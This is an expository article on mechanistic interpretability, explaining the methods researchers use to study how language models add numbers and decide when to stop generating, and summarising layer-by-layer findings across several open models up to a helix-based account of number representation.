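# Internal algorithms language models use for arithmetic and for controlling output length

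## How a language model reads numbers and how researchers look inside it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train them on very large collections of text, adjusting billions of numerical weights until the predictions become good. Developers design the training, but they do not write the procedures a trained network uses to answer a question. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to recover those learned procedures from a network's internal activity.

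Arithmetic and text length suit this kind of research because anyone can check the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, answers the prompt "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any steps. Models also start a new line when the current one is full and finish their answers at a sensible length, although their input is only a sequence of identifiers, with no picture of the page and no letters to count.

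### From text to the next token

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, digits or short groups of digits) and replaces each token with its ID number from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has an entry for 36, the model receives an arbitrary ID that doesn't indicate that 36 is one more than 35. A word's ID doesn't indicate how many letters the word has either, so a model that keeps its lines within a set width must have learned those counts during training.

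Suppose the sum arrives as four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The model looks up a learned vector for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position, a long list of numbers to which every later part of the network adds something. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer makes two such additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

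$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. Because each step is an addition, the final state equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the parts, and researchers can ask how much any one part contributed.

The first addition to the stream comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. The stream at = starts with no information about 36 or 59, but the model has to produce the answer there. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at = with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream at =. Because a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, the stream at 36 never contains information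 about 59, and the first position where the sum could appear is that of 59.

Copying both operands into one vector does not add them as numbers. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, makes the second addition, and it works on one position at a time:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Each neuron in the MLP computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, applies $\sigma$, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A neuron can therefore respond to a pattern involving both operands and make the answers that fit that pattern more likely.

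After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the state at the "=" token into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, the surrounding software picks a token, and the whole network runs again with that token appended. Each run is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for every prompt, so a model that answers without written steps has to do its arithmetic within that fixed number of layers.

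### How tokenizers split numbers

Early tokenizers built their vocabularies from the most frequent character sequences in the training text, so 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. Developers have since adopted more regular schemes. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen family split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have one token for every string of one, two or three digits. The running example therefore becomes 3, 6, +, 5, 9, = in Qwen and 36, +, 59, = in Llama 3.

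Grouping digits from the left causes a problem with longer numbers. The tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208, 0, so a digit's place value depends on the length of the whole number, which the token does not indicate, as *IGC* (2025) observes for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured the effect in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by inserting commas, which force the groups to line up from the right (8, 302, 080). On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4. In GPT-3.5, other separators worked about as well, which rules out the familiar look of commas as the explanation, and extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help, which rules out the additional computing steps. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of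 the left-grouped problems right, and nearly every wrong answer had a wrong fourth digit, the first digit of the second output token. This consistency suggests a systematic procedure with a fault in it, more than vague recall of similar sums.

Tokenization also determines how much of an answer the model must produce in one forward pass. A model with grouped tokens must produce 95 all at once, while a single-digit model writes the 9 first and computes the 5 on the next pass, with the 9 as part of its input. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, setting the input and output schemes independently. Models with the same output scheme had similar training curves, whatever their input scheme. The pattern was less clear among the five best checkpoints of each design, where both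 designs with different input and output schemes ended up near 99% accuracy. The same researchers surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models they evaluated split numbers. A mechanism found in a single-digit model may not exist in a grouped one, since the two had different tasks to learn.

A model that writes numbers one digit at a time starts from the left, whereas people add from the right and carry leftwards. The model therefore has to work out any carry into the first digit before it writes the others. In 36+59, the tens digits add up to 8, but the answer starts with 9 because 6+9 carries a 1. A carry can pass through every column, so changing the last digit of an input by one can change the first digit of the answer: 347+652 is 999, but 347+653 is 1000.

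Baeumel and colleagues looked for traces of this look-ahead by training one set of models to write the units first and another to write in the normal order. They then tried to read the later digits of the answer from the internal state at the = sign, where guessing is right 10% of the time. With the units first, they could read the second digit to be written with 11% accuracy in models that used single digits throughout and 12% in models with grouped input and single-digit output. In normal order, accuracy was 29% and 69%, respectively. The normal-order models had evidently worked out part of the later digits because the current digit depended on them. But training never rewarded the models for getting those later digits right at that point, so the look-ahead is a by-product and can stay incomplete.

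### How a response ends

A language model's vocabulary includes a special end-of-sequence token. The model scores this token at every step alongside the ordinary tokens, and the response ends when the software picks it. For a 200-token answer, the software picks an ordinary token 200 times and then picks the end-of-sequence token. The standard generating software doesn't store a target length, though operators can impose a hard limit.

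Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, expresses the decision as a margin, the score of the end-of-sequence token minus the best score among all other tokens:

$$m_t = z_{t,\mathrm{EOS}} - \max_{v \neq \mathrm{EOS}} z_{t,v}.$$

If the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the text continues while $m_t$ is at or below zero and ends once it turns positive. Dräger studied small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, but a transformer's output scores allow the same definition. The margin shows only when the text ends. An internal state can determine that time many steps earlier, while the margin is still negative, and the interesting question is what that state contains.

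A natural candidate is the remaining length, the number of tokens left before the end. *OUTLETS* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing resources, distinguishes predicting this length once, before the first output token, from updating the prediction during generation. Training a network to stop may itself lead it to keep track of length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which a model of nested brackets, trained without an end-of-sequence token, handled sequences up to ten times longer than any in its training data. They concluded that the token had introduced an implicit counter tied to the lengths seen in training.

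### Reading an internal state

The most common tool for finding such quantities is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a language model's internal activations. They run the language model on many prompts, save the state $h$ at one layer and position, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

to the known values of the property, where $g$ is a simple output function. This is a linear probe. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) contains a clean example. From the starting vectors of number tokens in GPT-2, a small model of 2019, linear probes predicted the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly (99.4, 98.5 and 99.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is full agreement). For division by 3, 7 and 9 the scores were slightly below zero. The method and the vectors were the same throughout, so the contrast tells us something about how GPT-2 represents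 numbers: it makes the last digit easy to read off and the remainder by 7 hard.

A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers of its own and can detect quantities that lie along curves. However, if a state contains 36 and 59 separately, a strong enough probe can learn to add them, and its success would look like evidence that the language model had already done so. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the simplest probe that works. A linear probe can miss a quantity that the state holds in some other form, so its failure doesn't prove the quantity is absent.

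The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding matrix to the state from an intermediate layer, as though the network had ended there. This gives a ranking of tokens at every depth. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied it after each attention and MLP step of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, to see at which layer the correct sum appears. However, intermediate layers may not store information in a format that the unembedding matrix can decode. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports cases in which a nonlinear decoder recovered information that lay entirely outside the directions the unembedding matrix uses. The correct sum may therefore be present at a middle layer even if the lens does not show it.

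### Changing an internal state

Probes and the logit lens leave the network as it is. The other methods alter something and watch the output.

Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value. Researchers can also remove a single direction. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe found, then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

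is the same state with that direction deleted. A drop in accuracy shows that the network needed what was there, without showing what it was for. An unchanged output proves less than one might hope, because later parts of the network can make up for the damage, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes three steps, applied here to the running example. First, researchers run the model on 36+59= and store the output of one attention head at the = sign. Second, they run it on 36+52=, whose answer is 88, and replace that head's output with the stored one. Third, they check whether the answer moves from 88 towards 95. If it does, the head's output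 carried information about the second operand that later layers could use. Researchers usually measure the shift in the scores of the two answers, which detects effects too small to change the top answer.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. To test a suspected "length" direction, for instance, a researcher adds a multiple of it at every step and measures whether the responses get longer or shorter.

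### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network to re-express the model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might represent "ends in 6".

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained up to 30 million such features to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, penalising both inaccurate imitation and too many active features. Putting the features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model that is easier to inspect. The imitation is rough. The best replacement model for a smaller 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest tokens. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add correction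 terms that make up the difference exactly, and hold the attention weights fixed at their original values. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph and keep only its most influential part, typically a tenth of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Their graph for 36+59 shows separate routes for the final digit and for the rough size of the answer.

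The method has two weaknesses. It holds attention fixed, so the graph shows what information moved to the = sign but not why the attention heads attended to the positions they did. And a replacement model with corrections can match every output of the original model while computing it differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by suppressing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions, which broadly agreed, with some deviations. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for drawing such graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

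### Readable, effective, used

These methods support claims of different strength, and much of the dispute over particular mechanisms comes from confusing these claims. Information is readable if a probe or lens can recover it from an internal state, effective if changing it changes the output, and used if the model relies on it when no one intervenes.

Probes can recover information that has no effect on a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from the parts of the state belonging to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes recovered little, so using probes alone would have led researchers to the wrong layers.

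Even when patching a direction changes the output, it can be hard to tell whether the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the model normally leaves idle. This can happen when one direction differs between the two prompts but is not read by any later component, while another could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching either direction alone does nothing. Patching along their sum changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, because the difference in the unread direction moves the state along the idle one. The researchers found real examples in how models identify names and recall facts. Methods that search for the most effective direction are especially prone to finding these misleading directions.

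Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the entire state from another run. Copying involves no search, so its effect is what the network itself produces at that point. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer on a movie-review task three times as far as copying the whole state did. The effects of the separate parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz searched for a direction that matched the effect of copying the whole state, instead of one with a large effect, most of the excess disappeared. A very strong steering or patching result is therefore no better evidence than a moderate one that the network uses a direction, and may be a reason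 to doubt it.

No single experiment establishes that a model uses a piece of information found inside it. The strongest evidence combines several results: deleting the information damages the behaviour being studied but not others, transplanting values from a different prompt shifts the answer by the predicted amount, and the effect is no larger than that of copying the whole state. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) treats transfer to a new prompt as a claim that needs its own test, since a component can pass the other checks and fail that one. Even good explanations are incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, meaning a set of connected components, typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

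### Control tests

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same design on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. The useful measure is the difference between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, nonlinear probes for the colours of objects had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models tested, but the control probes did as well or better. The label set had only about eight colours, so a probe could easily include the right one in ten guesses.

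Shuffling can also test for one suspected shortcut. For text length, the obvious one is position, since a probe could predict the remaining length from position alone if later tokens tend to have less text after them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in predicting which intermediate states would lead a model to a correct answer. Its control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves all of position's predictive value and removes any other. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

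Simple baselines serve the same purpose without modifying the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes that a probe should outperform the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features of the text. For a length probe, a fair baseline could use the prompt's length and the type of task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that even random features contain a good deal of decodable information.

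The corresponding control for an intervention is a random direction of the same size, or an equal number of randomly chosen components. Any large enough intervention will change a network's output, so the control shows whether the particular direction or components mattered. Dräger trained linear state space models, which are related to recurrent networks, to copy a sequence a requested number of times and then stop. Adding a fitted "number of copies" direction to the internal state made the models stop at the newly intended step in 91 to 98% of sequences. Adding random directions of the same length did so in at most 0.1%.

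## Where and when the sum is computed

Experiments on several open models suggest that in 36+59=, attention brings 36 and 59 separately to the = sign, the last position, and the MLPs there add them. The experiments give less support to the alternative, in which the model adds the numbers as early as the position of 59 and passes the sum to the = sign. The transfer appears to happen in the early-middle to middle layers, though the exact layers differ between models. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one between two papers may only reflect the numbering.

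### Tracing the route

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the first account of this route. They used causal mediation analysis, which here means applying activation patching to one component after another and measuring how far each shifts the answer. Their main model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each test they took two questions with the same operation but different numbers, such as "How much is 36 plus 59?" and "How much is 12 plus 70?". They patched the output of one attention or MLP block at one position from the first run into the second. If $r$ is the first answer (95) and $r'$ the second (82), the indirect effect of a component $z$ is

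$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right],$$

where $P$ is the probability in the ordinary second run and $P^*_z$ the probability after the patch. A large value means that this one output moves the model from 82 towards 95.

Large effects appeared in the first layer's MLP at the number tokens and, at the last position, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. The first-layer effect is unsurprising, since the questions differ at the number tokens. The effects at the last position are consistent with attention moving the numbers there and MLPs adding them, but a late MLP could also have a large effect just by passing the numbers on.

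To test whether a component carries the operands or the result, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of problems that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect, while one that carries the result should no longer have one. In GPT-J, the MLPs at the last position in the second half of the layers accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed and 4.4% when they matched. The effect of attention followed much the same pattern across layers in both tests, peaking at layer 13. The late MLPs' share also fell steeply in Pythia 2.8B (43.2% to 5.8%), in LLaMA 7B (36.1% to 7.5%) and in Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic (33.5% to 7.4%). LLaMA and Goat split numbers into digits, so the researchers tested them only on problems with one-digit answers.

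In arithmetic, the late MLPs do more than prepare a number for output. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt ("Paul has...") and 4.2% when it had to recall facts such as capital cities. At layer 19, half of the 400 most influential neurons were the same for sums written in digits and sums written in words. Sums shared 22 to 23% of these neurons with number-finding and 9 to 10%, about the level expected by chance, with factual recall.

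### A small number of attention heads

Stolfo and colleagues treated all the attention heads in a layer as one block. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested each of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads separately. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with no calculation ("42 nothing 34 is equal to" in place of "42 plus 34 is equal to"), held the other components at their original values, and measured the change in the correct answer's score. Fewer than 5% of the heads mattered much, and most of those were in layers 12 to 17. The largest effect they report was a 14.0% drop in the score, from replacing the output of a head in layer 12. Replacing the output of MLPs before layer 17 had almost no effect, while replacing that of later ones changed the score by about 10%.

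Replacing the outputs of the important heads with average values cut accuracy by about 70%, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%. Some of the important heads attended mainly to the numbers and others to the operator. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes a simpler test on Llama-7B that set each head to zero in turn and reran 1,600 questions. For 976 of the 1,024 heads, accuracy fell by at most 2%, but zeroing one head in layer 17 reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

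*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B into sparser units. On prompts like 36+62=, each unit fetches certain operands according to several unrelated patterns. The last position may therefore receive a collection of partial descriptions of each number, rather than a whole number copied by one attention head.

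For the prompt 4+3=, Zhang and colleagues also compared what each MLP added to the residual stream with the vectors for number tokens. The MLP outputs at layers 17 and 19 were closest to 3 and 4, those at layers 20 and 21 to 6 and 1, and those at layers 22, 23, 25 and 27 to 7. The neighbouring numbers 6 and 8 also ranked highly at layer 23, then dropped in rank. The researchers suggest that the model approximates the answer and then refines it. One example is limited evidence for this, but across 1,000 problems, later MLPs increasingly favoured the correct answer over other numbers.

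### How long the numbers can wait

Patching one component at a time shows where information has an effect, but not how little communication between positions a model needs. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing as much of that communication as they could. Their main model was Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31 here), and their main task was adding three numbers between 0 and 100, each a single token.

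First they made the tokens wait. For a waiting period of $L$ layers, they replaced the state at each position $t$ with an average over many prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{(L)} \mid \text{token } t\right].$$

In 36+59+4, the state at 59 becomes the average of the states at 59 in 12+59, 80+59 and so on. This average still reflects that 59 is the second number in a sum, but it contains no information about 36. The researchers then took the problems the full model solves and counted how many the altered model still solves, a measure they call faithfulness. Faithfulness stayed high with a wait of up to 15 layers and collapsed at 16.

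Next they restricted attention in the remaining layers. Each position except the last could attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the text, while the last position could attend to the others for a limited number of layers. Two such layers were enough for the network to still solve 99.5% of the three-number sums that Llama-3-8B gets right, with layers 0 to 14 for waiting, layers 15 and 16 for transfer, and no communication between positions after that.

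The waiting layers are still necessary. When the researchers processed each token in isolation during those layers, or skipped the layers and used the starting vectors, faithfulness was zero. The layers apparently have to prepare each number's state for its role in a sum, though this doesn't yet require the other numbers' values.

Mamidanna and colleagues checked this result in the full model by stopping the last position from attending to the other tokens, one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every task, and doing it in layer 16 reduced performance on all but two. Those layers have 64 heads, and the full model still scored 98.8% on three-number sums with 59 of them removed. Of the five remaining heads, one attended mostly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third. Mamidanna and colleagues note that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024)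 had already located heads for two-number problems in the same layers.

A later experiment on the same model locates the end of the transfer more precisely. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, used sums of two numbers up to 999 and copied whole residual states between prompts. Yan counts layers from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering. Copying the last position's state after layer 16 or earlier never transferred the other prompt's answer, and copying it after layer 17 or later always did. Copying the states at all the other positions transferred the answer about 99% of the time in early layers and almost never in late ones. Switching off attention from layer 17 onwards brought accuracy close to zero, but switching it off from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. Two different methods therefore identify the same layer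 as the last in which Llama-3-8B needs attention for a short sum.

The same two-layer route is less complete for other problems. In Llama-3-8B it kept 85.4% of correct answers for A+B, 98.7% for A−B, 88.7% for division and 71.0% for multiplication. For addition, that share depended on the wording. It rose to 100% with "The sum of A and B is", but fell to 0.5% when the same sum appeared in a story about two people's cookies and to 0.1% in a line of Python code.

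Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the attention heads they identified did matter for word problems. Disabling them in LLaMA2-7B lowered accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, from 34.7% to about 12%. The two studies used different models, but their results are also compatible, because disabling heads tests whether a model needs them, while the other study tested what is enough. To solve a word problem, a model may use the same heads to fetch the numbers but also need earlier exchanges between tokens to work out which operation to apply.

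Some models need a longer transfer. In GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues' best version had 9 layers of waiting followed by 8 of transfer (layers 9 to 16), and it kept only 64.7% of correct additions. Pythia-6.9B needed 7 layers of transfer and kept 62.0%. The GPT-J transfer layers largely overlap with layers 11 to 18, the band Stolfo and colleagues found by patching. Since two different methods found a broad band in GPT-J, the narrow one in Llama-3-8B looks like a real difference between the models. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that so little happens at the earlier positions because a model is trained to predict the next token at each position, and at 59 that token is an = sign or another operator, so adding early doesn't directly improve the prediction.

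### When the answer becomes readable

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, asked a different question of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions. It answers 97.29% of additions with one to six digits correctly. Yan trained a separate linear probe at each layer on the state at the last position (a space after the = sign) and also applied the logit lens. The results fall into four stages:

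1. **The form of the problem.** Probes distinguished sums with the larger number first, sums with the smaller number first, and sums of a number with itself. Trained on two-digit numbers, they were nearly perfect on four-digit numbers by layer 14.
2. **Carries and the sum.** Probes for whether a column produces a carry improved from layer 14 and were close to 100% by layer 19. Probes for the sum rose sharply around layer 16 and levelled off near 100% from layer 19.
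3. **The digits of the answer.** Probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits reached high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28.
4. **The output token.** Under the logit lens, the correct token first reached the top rank somewhere between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 (45.4% of 1,000 problems).

Yan acknowledges that this evidence is only correlational. For example, the probe in the first stage needs information about both numbers to reliably tell 59+36 from 36+59, so some of that information reaches the last position before layer 15. But Mamidanna and colleagues could delete all such early information from the base model with little loss on many tasks, so a probe can read information there that the model largely doesn't need for those tasks.

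The order of the second and third stages may also partly reflect how Yan built the probes. Each sum probe distinguished sums within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit varies, and had 400 examples of every possible answer. The digit probes covered all three-digit sums and had 1,000 problems in total. The digits may therefore have been present well before layer 28, but in a form that was harder to learn from so few examples.

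A simpler explanation for the gap between the second and fourth stages is that the logit lens can miss an answer that a probe already finds. Mamidanna and colleagues' lens results on the base model fit this explanation, since the right answer began to appear among the top three tokens around layer 24, well after the last necessary attention. The output of two later heads also consistently matched the answer under the lens, but those heads attended mostly to the opening marker. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) intervened on ten components of this circuit and found that some of those that looked important under the lens had little causal effect. They also asked an AI agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to explain the components. It often took such lens signals as evidence of a cause and described seven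 of the ten wrongly.

### Swapping operands and operators in a larger model

GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers and solves 97% of additions with numbers up to 99 and 79% of those with numbers up to 520. When Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens to it, the correct answer to a small sum appeared as early as layer 26 and ranked first around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, the answer appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the model's high-confidence prediction only in the last layer. Yan's probes, which covered only three-digit answers, were not designed to detect this delay for larger sums.

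Baeumel and colleagues also used the lens to look for the two input numbers. Right after an attention step, the first number was the top-ranked token at some layer in 49% of problems, and the second number in 45%. In 64% of problems, exactly one of the two ever ranked first. They propose that the model treats addition like a function, with one number as an explicit argument and the other held in a less visible form that the MLPs gradually turn into the result.

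They then ran interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the two prompts differ in exactly one element. For the prompt "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", the other prompt changed either 62 to 93 or the plus sign to a minus sign. They replaced the attention output at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The probabilities were sensitive to replacements in layers 12 to 19. Replacing the output of layer 14 with the one from the subtraction prompt lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

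This result weakens the case for the function-like account. Under the lens, the plus sign stood out only at layer 37, more than twenty layers after the point where changing it altered the answer. If the lens can fail to show the operator for that many layers, it can fail to show an operand too, so a number's absence from the top rank is weak evidence of how the model stores it. The interventions support the more modest conclusion that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings information about the inputs to the last position. Baeumel and colleagues changed only one layer at a time, so the interventions don't show how few of those layers would be enough.

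Getting the numbers to the last position is not enough to solve the problem. GPT-2 XL also had the operands there, but it solved at most 8% of the problems in any of the test sets. Under the lens, its attention and MLP steps looked much alike, whereas those in GPT-NeoX-20B showed distinct roles.

The table compares the main results. The last column depends on the logit lens or a similar comparison with output tokens, so it may show the sum appearing later than the model computes it.

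| Model and number of layers | Inputs reach the last position | Result forms there | Answer readable as a token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 28 | 11–18 | MLPs at 19–20 | not tested | Stolfo and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B, 32 | 12–17 | MLPs from 17 | from 22 in one example | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, 32 | 15–16 | after 16 | from about 24 | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, 32 | not tested | sum readable by probe at 19 | 23–31 | Yan, 2025 |
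| GPT-NeoX-20B, 44 | 12–19 | not isolated | 26–34 for small sums, 35–44 for large | Baeumel and colleagues |

These results don't determine what the MLPs do with the numbers being added. The MLPs could rotate positions on a helix, combine many heuristic neurons, or handle the digits in separate circuits, and the results would still show the same layers.

### Sums with three numbers

The models differ most on problems with three numbers. Baeumel and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B problems such as 75+16−48, and it solved at most 12% of them. In 62% of cases, the lens showed at most one of the three numbers at the last position. The researchers suggest that the model fails because too little of the input reaches that position. This is only a possible explanation, because the lens also misses much of the input in problems the model solves.

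GPT-J also did poorly on three-number problems, solving less than 10%, so Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B further on such problems until it solved about 40%. Before that training, the only influential MLP at the last position was the one in the final layer. Afterwards, a group of middle-to-late MLPs had become influential, as in two-number sums, and the late MLPs' share of the total effect had risen from 13.5% to 24.7%.

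Llama-3-8B needed no such training. It solved 99.4% of A+B+C problems, and the two-layer route kept nearly all of those correct answers. It solved only 29.6% of A−B+C problems, and the route kept just 31.2% of those correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 97.7% of the A−B+C problems, and the same route kept 96.7% of its correct answers. The difference between the two models suggests that how many correct answers the route keeps depends more on how well the model has learned the task than on the number of operands.

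The waiting experiment shows that Llama-3-8B does not need to add 36 and 59 at the position of 59 and store 95 there before adding the third number. In the experiment, the state at 59 contained no information about 36 until layer 15, and after that layer the position could not attend to 36. The model could still form 95 at the last position before adding the third number, or it could combine all three numbers at once.

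There is little evidence on that point. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looks for the unwritten value a+b in word problems whose answer is a+b−c, using Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times in a loop. The value was not readable before the answer started and became readable only at a later position. Every problem began with an addition, so a general tendency to represent sums could have produced the same result. A follow-up with subtraction as the first step was inconclusive.

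## Adding numbers by rotation

According to one account of what the MLPs do, the model stores each number as a set of angles and adds the angles, much as a clock's hour hand moves forward five hours from nine and stops at two. There is good experimental evidence that angles describe how several language models store numbers. The evidence that models add by rotation is less direct, because researchers have only partly observed the step that would produce the new angle.

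### Numbers as angles

On a circle of period $T$, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360° \times a/T$, so numbers that differ by $T$ share a point. On a circle of period 10, the angle depends only on the last digit, so 6, 16 and 36 share a point. A network can store the position as the cosine and sine of the angle, a pair that researchers call a Fourier feature. A circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart.

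Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine four circles with a linear component, a value that grows in proportion to the number. They model the residual stream at a number's position as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

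with periods $T = [2, 5, 10, 100]$. $B(a)$ contains nine values, and the matrix $C$, which they fit to the model's activations, turns those values into a vector as long as the residual stream. With a single circle, the points would wind around the linear direction like a corkscrew, so they call the whole structure a helix.

To add two numbers in this form, a network adds their angles on each circle and ignores full turns. For 36+59:

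| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95, or close to it |

This procedure has no separate step for the carry. On the period-10 circle, 6+9 goes past a full turn and lands on 5, while the 9 in the tens place comes from the period-100 circle.

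The network has coordinates and not angles, so it needs the standard identities for a sum:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y.$$

On the period-10 circle, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). The angle-addition identities give (−1, 0), the point at 180°. Every term in these identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which is the hard part for a network because an ordinary MLP neuron cannot directly multiply two inputs.

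Reading out the answer is easier. Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score that is highest when its angles match those of the sum:

$$s(c) = \sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T} = \sum_T \left[\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi c}{T} + \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi c}{T}\right].$$

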